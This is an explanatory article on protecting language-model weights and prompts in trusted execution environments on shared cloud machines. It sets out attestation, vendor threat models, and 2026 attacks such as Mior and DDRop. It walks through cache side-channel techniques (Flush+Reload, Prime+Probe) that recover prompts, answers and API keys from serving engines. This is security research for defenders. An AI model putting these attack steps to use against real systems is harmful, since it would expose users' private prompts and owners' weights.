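# Keeping model weights and prompts secret in trusted execution environments on shared machines

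## Trusted execution environments, model serving and shared hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the area's memory and denies access to all other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. Cloud companies sell TEEs to customers who want to process confidential data on rented machines without trusting the company's staff or software.

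Running a language model is one such use. A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and it responds to a prompt, the text that a user sends. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes three parties with different interests. The model's owner wants to keep the weights secret from the other two, the user wants the same for prompts and answers, and the company providing the machine wants to assure both that it cannot see their data. Encrypting disks and network traffic is not enough, because the machine answers a prompt by multiplying the real weights by numbers derived from the real text, so both must be unencrypted somewhere while the model runs. Some cryptographic methods can compute on data that stay encrypted, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts their overhead at up to 10,000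 times. A TEE is the practical compromise, since weights and prompts are unencrypted only inside a boundary that the hardware enforces.

Clouds often run workloads from several customers, called tenants, on one physical machine. Tenants do not control the host, which is the operator's software (chiefly the hypervisor) that schedules virtual machines and manages their memory. A co-resident attacker is an adversary whose code runs on the same physical machine as the victim, and can be another tenant or the host itself. How well a trusted execution environment (TEE) resists such an attacker depends on how the TEE works and on which parts of the machine are still shared.

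### How the isolation works

AMD's current TEE, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains it starting with the hardware. The encryption engine sits in the memory controller, the part of the processor chip that handles traffic to main memory. A small security processor on the same chip generates a separate key for each virtual machine and loads it into the controller, where the hypervisor cannot read it. The engine encrypts data as they leave the chip and decrypts them as they return.

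Data inside the chip is unencrypted, both in the registers and in the caches, the small, fast memories that keep copies of recently used data close to the processor's cores. Encrypting at every cache access would be too slow, and the designers assume the chip itself is secure. A tenant's weights and prompts are therefore unencrypted in a cache that other tenants also use, and only access rules keep those tenants from reading them.

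Encryption also doesn't stop the host from rearranging memory, because the host still decides which physical page (usually 4 KiB) backs each address the virtual machine uses. It could restore an old copy of a page, or swap one page for another, without decrypting either. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table that records, for each physical page, which virtual machine owns it and at what address it should appear. The processor checks the page's entry in this table whenever the virtual machine accesses its private memory or the host tries to write to it. If the host substitutes a page, the new page lacks the mark that only the virtual machine can set, so the next access raises a fault and the virtual machine can shut itself down.

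Intel's counterpart, TDX, instead uses an Intel-signed module that sits between the host and each protected virtual machine and manages the address tables on the host's behalf (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, *TDXRay*). If the host tries to read private memory, the memory controller returns zeros.

Customers need a way to verify that the protection is on. Attestation provides this through a signed hardware report on what code a TEE is running. When an AMD machine assembles a protected virtual machine, the security processor hashes the starting memory page by page and adds each result to a running digest, so changing a single byte or the loading order changes the final value. The processor signs the digest with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture. The customer checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the digest with the value that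 the intended software should produce.

The digest covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and the initial state of the processor, but not files that the virtual machine loads after it starts. It identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is free of bugs. The scheme also depends on the signing key staying secret. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who chained firmware flaws on first-generation SEV-SNP chips to extract the seed of that key, which let them forge reports. A patch has since fixed the first flaw in the chain.

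For a model's owner, the main use of attestation is to decide who gets the key to the weights. The weights sit in ordinary cloud storage in encrypted form, and the key sits in a key management service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic lay out the handover as follows:

1. The program in the TEE opens an encrypted connection to the key service.
2. It sends an attestation report that includes a freshly made public key.
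3. The key service checks the signature and checks that the code is the code the owner approved.
4. The key service encrypts the weight key with that public key and sends it back, so that only the program in the TEE can recover it and decrypt the weights.

If the key service runs in the owner's account at the same cloud company, an intruder who takes over that account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. Running the service inside the TEE avoids this but is harder to engineer.

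Prompts can be protected in a similar way. The user's software checks the attestation report and encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it. Many services could also use a simpler design that decrypts prompts when they enter the provider's network and then forwards the text, but then the provider can read every prompt, however good the TEE is.

### SGX enclaves and confidential virtual machines

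Intel's older kind of TEE, the SGX enclave, protects only part of one program. Developers originally had to split their software by hand into protected and unprotected sections. Later tools such as Gramine, a thin layer that stands in for the operating system, let them move a whole application into an enclave with few changes. SGX is appealing because the customer has to trust so little code. Intel's *Confidential Computing* advertises it as having "the smallest trust boundary".

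TDX and SEV-SNP instead protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Ordinary Linux and AI software run in it without a rewrite, but the customer has to trust a complete operating system and its services. Chrapek and colleagues ran the Llama 2 models in both SGX and TDX and found TDX considerably easier to work with, especially for complex workloads.

AMD developed its present design in stages, so it matters which version an attack targeted. The first version, SEV, encrypted memory but left the processor's registers readable each time control passed to the host. SEV-ES encrypted the registers too. SEV-SNP then added the page table that catches substituted and replayed memory.

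The market has moved to the larger boundary. In October 2026 Intel announced that its Diamond Rapids server chips, due in 2027, will be the last to support SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, with support for existing platforms running into the early 2030s. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, points out that the replacement is not a direct equivalent, so organisations that use SGX to vouch for one specific component will have to rethink their designs. Research on SGX is still partly useful because the newer TEEs run on processors with the same kinds of shared parts. For example, researchers showed page-fault tracing, in which the host blocks memory pages and logs each attempt to use them, first on SGX and later on AMD's SEV.

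### One prompt's way through a server

Suppose a user sends "Hello World" to a model running in a confidential virtual machine with a GPU attached. The serving engine, the program that receives requests and feeds them to the model, decrypts the message on the CPU.

Next, the tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with a number, called a token. In an example from Hornetz and colleagues, "Hello" becomes 9,259 and " World" becomes 4,109. The tokenizer finds these numbers by looking up the pieces in a table in memory, typically on the CPU even when a GPU does everything else.

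The model uses the number 9,259 to pick a row from its embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. The table is part of the weights and usually sits in GPU memory with the rest of them, though some serving engines keep it in CPU memory because fetching a row takes hardly any arithmetic.

Then the GPU runs the vectors for the whole prompt through the model's layers at once, a phase called prefill. In each layer, the model computes two more vectors for every token, a "key" and a "value", which let later tokens draw on earlier ones. These do not change once computed, so the engine stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. In the one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, at the usual two bytes per number, the KV cache grows by 32 KiB for each token. The cache is derived from the prompt, so it should be kept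 just as secret.

Prefill ends by producing the first token of the answer. The decode phase then produces the rest one at a time. For each new token, the GPU runs the previous one through the layers, using the KV cache, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The engine uses these scores to pick the next token. Decoding continues until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. On the CPU, the engine then turns the tokens into text and encrypts the reply.

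| Step | Usual place | In plain form there |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting the request | CPU | Prompt |
| Tokenizing | CPU | Prompt, as text and as token numbers |
| Embedding lookup | GPU, sometimes CPU | Token numbers, embedding table |
| Prefill | GPU | Weights, KV cache for the prompt |
| Decode | GPU | Weights, growing KV cache, answer so far |
| Conversion to text | CPU | Answer |

The server loads the weights only once, when it starts. Usually, the TEE on the CPU decrypts them and re-encrypts them for transfer to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own memory. They stay there unencrypted for as long as the server runs. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a working example that serves an eight-billion-weight Llama model from a TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H200 GPU in confidential mode. Every transfer in this setup needs an extra copy between protected and unprotected memory. Intel wants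 to secure the CPU-GPU connection itself with an extension called TDX Connect. Chrapek and colleagues ran models of up to 70 billion weights on CPUs alone, in which case every row of the table belongs to the CPU.

### What tenants still share

Memory encryption gives each confidential virtual machine its own key, but the machines can still share a processor. The closest sharing happens within a core. Many server chips let one core run two instruction streams, called hardware threads, at the same time (Intel calls this Hyper-Threading). The two threads compete for the same execution units and use the same innermost caches and internal buffers. Operators can switch hardware threads off, and AMD's attestation report records whether they have. ServeTheHome's *Intel Xeon 7 Diamond Rapids Now Slated for 2027* reports that Diamond Rapids will not have Hyper-Threading, though the feature should return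 in the next generation. Even without hardware threads, tenants can take turns on a core, and one may leave traces in its caches and branch predictors, the circuits that guess which instructions come next.

Tenants on different cores still share the last-level cache, the largest cache on the chip. Sistla's *Diamond Rapids* presents a layout in which each core has its own cache, groups of cores share a last-level cache, and all cores reach main memory and devices through central hubs. The hubs contain the memory controllers, and the interconnect, the wiring between parts of the chip, carries every tenant's traffic. Heavy use by one tenant can measurably slow another. On Intel machines with two processors, the link between them encrypts all data that crosses it, which hides the contents but does not reduce the traffic.

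Finally, tenants share software. Tenants in separate virtual machines each have their own operating system but depend on the host's drivers for disks and networks. Tenants in containers, a lighter form of separation, share one operating system kernel and its GPU driver.

### Access patterns and contents

All these shared parts can create side channels, which are indirect effects of a computation, such as its timing, that can reveal a secret. The standard example is a cache, which returns data faster than main memory does. An attacker who can time the right operations may therefore learn which part of the cache a victim has just used. Processor makers mostly do not promise that their TEEs will prevent such leaks.

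The attacker learns an access pattern this way, which is the sequence of memory locations a program touches, but not the contents of those locations. This is harmless for many programs, but a language model's first steps turn the text of the prompt into memory addresses. The clearest example is the embedding table, where a row's address is the start of the table plus the token number times the length of a row. In the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2, each row holds 2,048 two-byte numbers, or 4,096 bytes, which is exactly the size of a page. If the CPU does the lookup, anyone who finds out which page it touched can work out the token without decrypting anything. If the model is openly published, the contents of the row are already public, and only the choice of row is secret.

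The more finely an attacker can observe a memory access pattern, the more it reveals. In the tokenizer that Hornetz and colleagues examined, Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens occupy 2,175 pages, about 59 to a page, so an attacker who knows the page still has dozens of candidate tokens. Processors cache memory in much smaller units, usually lines of 64 bytes, and an attacker who knows the line has only one or a few candidates.

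In a leak of contents, the attacker obtains the stored values themselves, for instance from data left in a processor's internal buffers or in memory that the system has passed from one tenant to another without clearing it. Clearing buffers and memory between tenants removes this leftover data, but neither clearing nor a stronger cipher hides the pattern of a program's memory accesses. To hide that pattern, the program has to be data-oblivious, meaning that its memory accesses look the same whatever secret it handles.

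Access patterns reveal much less about a model's weights than about its prompts. A standard model reads all its layers in the same order for every token, whatever the values of the weights, so the pattern can reveal the number and size of the layers but little about those values. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so the weights they read vary with the text, and this variation also leaks mainly information about the prompt.

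## Which attackers the hardware is designed to stop

Intel and AMD designed their current TEEs mainly to protect against the host, as Kleen and Reshetova explain in *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification*. Other attackers may also want the prompts or weights. A customer renting another virtual machine on the same server sees far less than the host does, while an attacker who can open the server's case can do things that no software can.

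### Four attacker positions

| Attacker | Controls | Can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant in a neighbouring virtual machine | Its own virtual machine | How fast its own code and memory run, which the victim's activity affects |
| Fellow user of the same serving engine | The content and timing of its own requests | Its own answers and how long they take |
| Hostile or compromised host | Hypervisor, often also the BIOS (start-up firmware) and attached devices | When the victim touches each page, cache activity, traffic in and out |
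| Person with physical access | Memory modules, circuit boards, cables | Signals between the processor and memory |

Ordinary virtualisation already stops a neighbouring tenant from reading another customer's memory, so the tenant has to infer what the victim is doing from hardware they share, such as the last-level cache.

Another user of the same service needs only an account to attempt an attack. The serving engine handles all users' requests inside the same TEE, so the hardware does not separate users from one another. Any separation has to come from the engine's own code.

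The host can observe the victim far better than any other software attacker can. Because it controls scheduling, it can choose what runs beside the victim and pause the victim at a convenient moment to take a measurement. The attacker could be someone other than the cloud company. In its coverage of StackWarp, an attack on SEV-SNP, SecurityWeek names rogue employees and intruders who have broken into the provider's systems.

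A software bug can occasionally give a tenant the host's powers. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* describes one from November 2026 in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. On AMD servers where the operator lets tenants run their own hypervisors, the bug lets those tenants reach the host's memory. Fixed kernels exist, but Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix on 21 November. Bugs like this are a good reason to care about hostile hosts even if a customer trusts the cloud company completely.

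### How a tenant comes to share the victim's machine

A neighbouring tenant must first get a virtual machine onto the victim's physical machine, whereas the host is already there and a fellow user reaches it by sending a request. The provider's scheduling software decides where each new virtual machine runs, but the tenant can rent many, check each for signs of the victim, and give up the ones that landed elsewhere. If the victim runs a public service, the tenant can check by sending it requests and watching whether the tenant's own memory accesses slow down at the same moments. This costs money and takes patience but requires no special privilege.

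Language models add a second obstacle, because a popular service runs many copies of its model on many servers and sends each request to whichever is free. An attacker who shares a server with one copy can spy on whoever uses that copy, but a particular person's prompt may go to another server. An attacker who wants the weights can target any of the servers, because every copy has the same weights. However, a model that uses every GPU in a server probably shares that server with few other tenants.

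An ordinary tenant that shares a server with its victim may not do so for long, because cloud companies move running virtual machines between servers for maintenance. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel added support for moving protected virtual machines in TDX 1.5. The host carries out the move, so a hostile host can choose which virtual machines share a server.

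### What AMD, Intel and NVIDIA promise

AMD described the attackers that SEV-SNP is designed to stop in a January 2020 white paper, which it still cites when researchers report attacks. AMD trusts its own chip, the security processor on it, and the protected virtual machine. It assumes that everything else is malicious and may be working together, including the BIOS, the hypervisor, device drivers, plugged-in devices and other virtual machines. For the earlier SEV and SEV-ES, AMD had assumed a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", so those versions were not designed to stop a deliberately malicious host.

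Under its threat model, AMD promises to keep a virtual machine's memory and registers confidential. It also promises integrity, which it defines to mean that when a virtual machine reads a private page, it gets either the value it last wrote there or an exception. AMD doesn't promise that the virtual machine will run, since the host can refuse to schedule it.

The hardware is designed to stop some physical attacks. Encryption defeats someone who removes the memory chips and analyses them elsewhere, but AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus (the wires between processor and memory) while the machine is running. It excludes them because, it says, they are very complex and need a lot of local access and resources.

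AMD also excludes most side channels. The white paper's table of threats lists cache attacks, tracking of page accesses and tracking through performance counters as unmitigated in every version of SEV. An optional feature protects against some attacks on the branch predictor.

Intel's threat model is much the same as AMD's. In its white paper on TDX, Intel lists protection for the confidentiality and integrity of memory and processor state, and for the integrity of address translation. Swidowski and colleagues, who reviewed TDX at Google in collaboration with Intel, describe the intended attacker as a malicious or compromised host environment, including the hypervisor, the BIOS and other virtual machines, even protected ones. Intel excludes availability for the same reason AMD does. Hornetz and colleagues add that Intel explicitly leaves developers to deal with side channels in the processor's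 shared parts.

Intel has nevertheless added some countermeasures. One of them, in TDX, guards against single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the victim after every instruction. Intel classes such features as "defense in depth", meaning extra layers on top of the main guarantee. In 2024, researchers at the University of Lübeck published two techniques for attacking these features. In its response, *TDXDown* (2024), Intel accepted that the first technique violates the purpose of the feature, but described the researchers' claim as one about attackers exploiting cryptographic software that was already vulnerable.

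NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protected boundary to a GPU's memory and execution, which a CPU's TEE cannot protect by itself. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) identify this as the main difference between NVIDIA's H100 and the CPU platforms they survey. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say such a GPU must encrypt its output, prove its state through attestation, and turn off debugging and measurement features during the computation, because memory dumps and performance counters could leak secrets. They still consider side channels that reveal the contents of isolated GPU memory a risk.

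Vendors usually fix a flaw only if it breaks one of these promises. Swidowski and colleagues found one bug that let the host take over a TDX virtual machine completely, and four that leaked confidential memory from Intel's TDX module. Intel fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. Attestation reports include version numbers, so a customer can refuse a machine that runs outdated protection software.

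Someone with access to the motherboard can attack the system by making two addresses point to the same memory. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD says it plans no mitigation because this attack is outside the threat model.

Vendors usually declare side channels out of scope. AMD did so in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026), which concerns features that divide cache space and memory bandwidth among virtual machines. A malicious hypervisor can use these features to measure a virtual machine's activity. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) gives the same answer about a toolkit that traces protected virtual machines on production SEV-SNP hardware, but it also points to two features of AMD's newer Zen 5 processors. One hides encrypted memory from the host, and the other blocks access to the performance counters. So AMD sometimes closes a channel it never promised to close, at least for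 customers who buy the newer chips.

### Whose job it is to stop side channels

The vendors mainly argue that software can solve the problem and, in security work, normally does. Programmers who write cryptographic libraries already avoid memory accesses that depend on a secret, and AMD asks other developers to do the same. In an April 2026 announcement about TDXRay, an attack that recovers prompts from a TDX virtual machine, Intel said that software inside the TEE can mitigate such attacks if developers follow its guidance on side channels.

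AMD concentrated on protecting customers' data rather than preventing fingerprinting, in which the host watches access patterns to work out what code a virtual machine is running. AMD reasons that customers usually care more about their data than about which version of a database they run.

Hornetz and colleagues object that this shifts the burden to application developers, who have no practical, general-purpose tools for measuring leaks or stopping them. The objection is strong for language models. A cryptographic library is fairly small and written by specialists with side channels in mind, whereas a model server combines an operating system, a serving engine, a tokenizer and many other libraries, most of them written for speed. All of this software runs unmodified in a confidential virtual machine, but following the vendors' advice on side channels would in effect mean rewriting some of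 it.

AMD's argument about fingerprinting is also weaker for language models. It depends on access patterns mostly identifying code, but access patterns in a tokenizer or an embedding table can identify the words of the prompt.

The vendors have a point, because software can often fix a leaking step once somebody has found it. Hornetz and colleagues built a data-oblivious tokenizer that ran at an acceptable speed, but they regard such repairs as a stopgap and want long-term investment in the hardware. Finding the leaks is harder, and the official reviews don't necessarily help. Swidowski and colleagues acknowledged the risk of leaks through memory access patterns but left them out of their assessment of TDX. Daniel Moghimi of Google worked on both that assessment and TDXRay, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission.

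### What private inference services assume

According to Hornetz and colleagues, most deployments of confidential virtual machines also leave these side channels out of their threat models. The AI systems they describe include Google's use of TEEs for generative AI, Meta's private processing for WhatsApp, and Microsoft Azure's combination of confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Google's own reviewers, Swidowski and colleagues, write that customers may pay a third party to check attestation reports but must decide for themselves whether the environment is trustworthy enough for their workload.

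In their design for confidential inference, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE. They want other applications on the same host to have no way of reaching a user's data. They list CPU cache side channels, physical access and escapes from one virtual machine into another as "systemic" risks, which an inference service inherits from the technology it is built on. They note that some of these risks may be out of scope.

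The paper's main remedy is to watch for published vulnerabilities and install patches promptly. That works for bugs like the five in TDX, but not for a side channel that the vendor has declined to patch. The paper also lists protection against side-channel attacks among the benefits of hardware isolation, which is more than AMD or Intel promises.

There is a similar gap in protection against physical attacks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by RAND, an American research institute, that defines five levels of security for model weights. The top two are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states, and RAND asks for TEEs that protect against physical attacks at both levels. AMD explicitly doesn't offer that protection for the memory bus of a running machine.

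Amazon designed its Nitro System to prevent its own operators from accessing customers' machines at all. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find such controls hard to verify, although a third party has examined Amazon's. The definition they quote from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, sets a fairly modest aim for all TEEs, which is to make theft by the platform's operator "not an economically or logically viable attack".

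### Mior, DDRop and diverted connections

A side channel leaks information from a TEE without breaking its isolation. In 2026, researchers also published attacks that break the isolation or the attestation itself.

XCA's *Mior* (2026) attacks AMD's SEV-SNP during start-up, when the security processor fills in the table that records which virtual machine owns each page. The attack changes the routing inside the chip so that the security processor's reads and writes go to an attacker's device instead of main memory. The ETH Zurich team used a graphics card as that device. The team believes the security processor read the values back to check them and received the expected values from the card. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, remained uninitialised.

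The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team switched on debugging for a confidential virtual machine that had it disabled, then used the security processor's debug commands to read and write the virtual machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts on an EPYC 9135, a current server chip, with SEV-SNP and its optional hiding of encrypted memory turned on. The team suspects that two older generations are also vulnerable but didn't test them.

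In a second test, the researchers gave a malicious virtual machine the digest of a harmless one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software. A model owner's key service, which releases the key to the weights based on such a report, could then send the key to the malicious machine.

The Mior attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a suitable device. A tenant might be able to rent the device, a graphics card, but not control of the hypervisor or BIOS. AMD includes a malicious BIOS among the attackers its hardware is meant to stop. It has listed new SEV firmware dated 12 August, and platform firmware is planned for server makers in December. *SKYFALL*, an attack made public the same week, also requires privileged software.

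Intel and AMD encrypt memory in their server TEEs, but to cover very large memories they omit a guarantee called freshness, so the processor can't tell whether a value it decrypts is the latest one. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and drops chosen writes. The old encrypted value stays in place, and the processor later reads it as if it were new.

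On an up-to-date Intel TDX system, they used this against the page tables that decide which memory a virtual machine can reach:

1. The attacker leaves prepared data in a piece of memory, which TDX later takes for a new page table.
2. Intel's TDX module writes empty entries there, and the device drops those writes.
3. The prepared data now serves as the page table, which gives the attacker's own virtual machine access to any physical address.
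4. The attacker corrupts the victim's settings. Each attempt has a 50% chance of turning on debug mode, after which the host can copy the victim's memory unencrypted.
5. The attacker restores the original settings, and the victim notices nothing.

On TDX, a DDRop attacker can also overwrite the digest of its own virtual machine and pass attestation as trusted software. TDX's stronger, optional integrity mode doesn't prevent this forgery. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers demonstrated stealing a victim's memory only in the default mode. DDRop also works against SEV-SNP and the current server version of SGX.

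The parts for the attack cost $159, excluding labour and development, so AMD's 2020 argument that bus attacks take significant resources now looks weaker. The argument about access still holds, because an attacker needs brief physical access to the server and then control of the host. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that attackers could get access through rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, or governments that compel it. A tenant who rents a virtual machine over the internet has neither physical access nor control of the host.

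The third attack targets the connection between a user and a TEE. Attested TLS adds attestation to TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on how an attacker can divert an attested TLS connection. The user's software verifies a legitimate server and then encrypts its data for a malicious one, because the check establishes which software is running but not which machine is at the other end. Sardar's team tested seven methods of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. Affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

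To exploit this flaw, an attacker needs a compromised machine to receive the data and a way to direct the user's connection to that machine. Renting a virtual machine on the same host as the victim provides neither, since a tenant doesn't control other customers' network traffic.

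## Recovering text through a shared processor cache

A tenant who controls neither the host nor the network still shares the processor's caches with the victim. Reads from a cache are faster than reads from main memory. On one Intel machine, *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) measured about 100 clock cycles when the data was in the cache (a hit) and about 370 when it was not (a miss). The difference is far less than a microsecond, but any program can measure it without special privileges.

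Three research teams have used this difference to recover text from language models. All three ran the attacker and the victim as two programs under the same operating system, outside a TEE. Their results show how much text a cache can leak. Whether text still leaks when the two programs run in separate, encrypted virtual machines depends on how the attacker measures the difference.

### Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe

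Flush+Reload works when the attacker and the victim share memory, which is common within one operating system. When several programs open the same file, such as a software library or a model, the system usually keeps one copy in memory and lets all of them read it. The attacker can already read this copy, but Flush+Reload also reveals which parts the victim uses and when.

1. The attacker flushes one line of the shared memory, which removes it from every cache.
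2. The attacker waits while the victim runs.
3. The attacker reads the line and times the read.
4. A fast read means that the victim has used the line in the meantime and so brought it back into the cache. A slow read means that it probably hasn't.

Each measurement concerns a single 64-byte line, which makes the method very precise.

Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. It works because processors divide a cache into sets, each with room for only a few lines (often 8 to 16). A line's address determines which set it goes into, so lines from all over memory can displace one another.

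1. The attacker fills one set with its own data.
2. The attacker waits while the victim runs.
3. The attacker reads its own data again and times the reads.
4. If a read is slow, another program has pushed some of the attacker's data out, so that program must have used an address belonging to this set.

The attacker doesn't learn which address the victim accessed. The innermost data cache of a typical desktop processor has only 64 sets. On a machine with 8 GB of memory, more than 100 million addresses map to each set (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026, *Detokenization Leaks*).

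### Why an embedding lookup names its token

In the embedding table of Llama 3.1 8B, each token has a row of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a row takes up 8 KiB, or 128 cache lines. Only that token uses those lines, so an attacker who finds that the victim has just used any of them knows the token.

One observation of one cache line is enough to identify which entry of an embedding table was read. Cryptographic tables are much harder to read this way. In the lookup-table version of the AES cipher, a standard test case for cache attacks, 16 entries share each line, so an attacker has to combine observations from many encryptions to work out the key.

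The answer leaks in the same way as the prompt, because the model feeds each token it generates back in as input and looks up that token's row too. The attacker needs no secret information about the model, because the file format reveals where each row is and the vocabulary that links token numbers to text is usually public.

One of three practical obstacles is noise, because data can enter a cache for reasons unrelated to the victim. Processors fetch data early when they predict a program will read it, and the attacker's own measurements can trigger this. On a recent Intel desktop chip, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, at first got 5.6 million false hits per second and had to redesign their measurement to avoid them.

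Eviction is another problem for the attacker. A running model pulls large amounts of data through the caches, which soon pushes the embedding row out again. An attacker who checks thousands of rows in turn may return to the right one after it has been evicted.

The last obstacle is working out the order of the prompt's tokens. During prefill, the engine looks them all up at almost the same moment, often on several cores, so the attacker sees which tokens the prompt contains but not their order. Answers don't have this problem, because the model generates them one token at a time.

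### Watching the embedding table

Adiletta and Sunar used Flush+Reload on a machine with an Intel Comet Lake processor and an NVIDIA 2070 Super GPU. Their attacker was an ordinary program running on a core close to the victim's. It had no access to the GPU, but it did need to share the memory that held the model file.

The model ran on the GPU, so it is not obvious why the CPU's caches would reveal anything. Adiletta and Sunar suspect NVIDIA's unified memory, which keeps CPU and GPU copies of data in sync. Gao and colleagues, who attacked the same serving engine, llama.cpp, give a simpler reason that may apply here too. They note that most engines for personal computers do the embedding lookup on the CPU by default, even when the rest of the model runs on the GPU.

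To limit eviction, Adiletta and Sunar watched only part of the vocabulary at a time. About 200 tokens out of 128,000 worked best, because a smaller set missed too many words and a larger one made each round of checks too long. For plain English, they chose the most common words in film dialogue and recovered up to 40% of the tokens in a single answer. Those tokens revealed little about the answer's subject, because the list consisted mainly of articles, conjunctions and prepositions.

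The result for passwords and similar secrets is more worrying. The researchers had a user paste an API key (a password for a software service) into a prompt and ask for a script that used it. Random strings like this split into tokens from a fairly small pool, so a short watch list covers most of the tokens. With 200 to 300 tokens on the list, one exchange leaked 80% of the key. Recovering the whole key took 12 to 18 exchanges, so this works only for keys that keep reappearing in a conversation.

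Gao and colleagues watched every row of the table instead of a selection. They assumed that the victim had installed a harmless-looking program containing the spy code, and that the victim's engine did its embedding lookups on the CPU. The program has no special privileges and never sends the model a request, but it can read the model file. They tested three Intel desktop processors (12700KF, 13900K and 14900K) paired with an NVIDIA 3060 GPU.

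They used the timing of the model's output to correct for noise. A model generates tokens at a nearly constant rate, about 100 per second in one of their tests, whereas false hits occur at random times. A hit between the expected times is therefore probably false, and an expected time with no hit suggests a missed token. The team trained a language model on artificial data to use these clues, delete the false tokens and guess the missing ones from context.

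A second language model put the prompt's jumbled tokens back in order. It also received the recovered answer, which helps because answers often repeat the terms of the question.

Across five victim models, the recovered answers had an average character-level similarity of 94.8% to the originals, and the recovered prompts averaged 82.7%. Similarity for prompts depends heavily on length, because the number of possible token orders grows very quickly with each extra token. For prompts of around 200 tokens, similarity fell to about a third.

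Gao and colleagues also counted how often the recovered text was close enough in meaning to the original to expose private content, using a threshold based on a survey of 100 people. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of prompts. Most of that success comes from the recovered answer, since reconstructing prompts from it alone, without the prompt's own tokens, still succeeded 95.8% of the time. Adding the prompt's tokens raised character-level similarity from 55% to 76% in that comparison. They mainly add the exact wording, which matters for names and numbers. The attack recovered "freddy krueger" from one prompt, although the name never appeared in the training data.

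The attack worked on all ten engines the team tried when the model ran on the CPU, and on nine of them when it ran on the GPU. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers, which did the embedding lookup on the GPU, so the lookup didn't go through the CPU's caches.

### Watching the conversion back to text

Moving the embedding table to the GPU still leaves some lookups on the CPU. The engine has to turn each generated token number into text using a decode table, which normally stays in CPU memory. Weiss and colleagues attacked this step. Their attack could recover only answers, but it worked regardless of where the embedding table was stored.

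The decode table sits in the victim's private memory, where Flush+Reload cannot observe it, but the code that reads the table belongs to a library that the operating system shares between programs. The researchers used Flush+Reload on that code to detect the start of each conversion, and caught 97.7% of conversions without a false alarm. They then immediately used Prime+Probe on the innermost cache to see which of its sets the conversion touched.

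This cache belongs to a single core, so the attacker has to run on the same core as the victim, using its other hardware thread. The attacker first has to send requests to the victim's server to learn which cache patterns go with which tokens. In one setup, 250 specially designed requests were enough and took about six minutes. The patterns change when the server restarts, so the attacker then has to learn them again.

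Even with this preparation, a single measurement reveals very little, because the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and about 2,000 of them share each of the 64 sets. A classifier correctly identified the token from one measurement less than 1% of the time. The team instead sorted the patterns into 64 groups and trained a language model to turn a sequence of groups into plausible text. Few sequences of words both fit the pattern and make sense, so the model can use context to fill in much of the information missing from the cache measurements.

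The team used an older Intel laptop chip (i7-8650U) and a desktop chip (i7-11700K). Depending on the setup, an AI judge rated 57% to 87% of recovered general-purpose answers and 60% to 93% of recovered medical answers as equivalent in meaning to the originals.

These numbers probably overstate how well the attack works. The judge accepted one reconstruction in which "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" became "Cyanobacteria and fungi", which loses the medical information an eavesdropper would want. The researchers also matched recorded cache measurements to existing texts instead of spying on a model in normal use. When they attacked a live assistant built on the OpenClaw agent software, they recovered the gist of 30% of the answers' opening segments, compared with 62% in the matching controlled test. On a newer, 13th-generation Intel chip, the success rate for opening segments was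 32% to 38%.

### What changes when the attacker is in another virtual machine

The three attacks rest on different assumptions, and not all of these hold between two tenants of a cloud.

| Attack | Memory shared with the victim | Attacker's position | Requests to the victim's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adiletta and Sunar | Model file | Core close to the victim's | None |
| Gao and colleagues | Model file | Any core | None |
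| Weiss and colleagues | Library code | Same core as the victim | At least a few hundred |

All three need shared memory, which separate virtual machines normally don't have. They could share memory if the host merged identical pages to save space, a practice called deduplication. A tenant could then share the victim's pages by loading the same public model. But cloud companies have turned off deduplication between customers. *Malware Guard Extension* (2017) already described Flush+Reload as impractical in the cloud for this reason.

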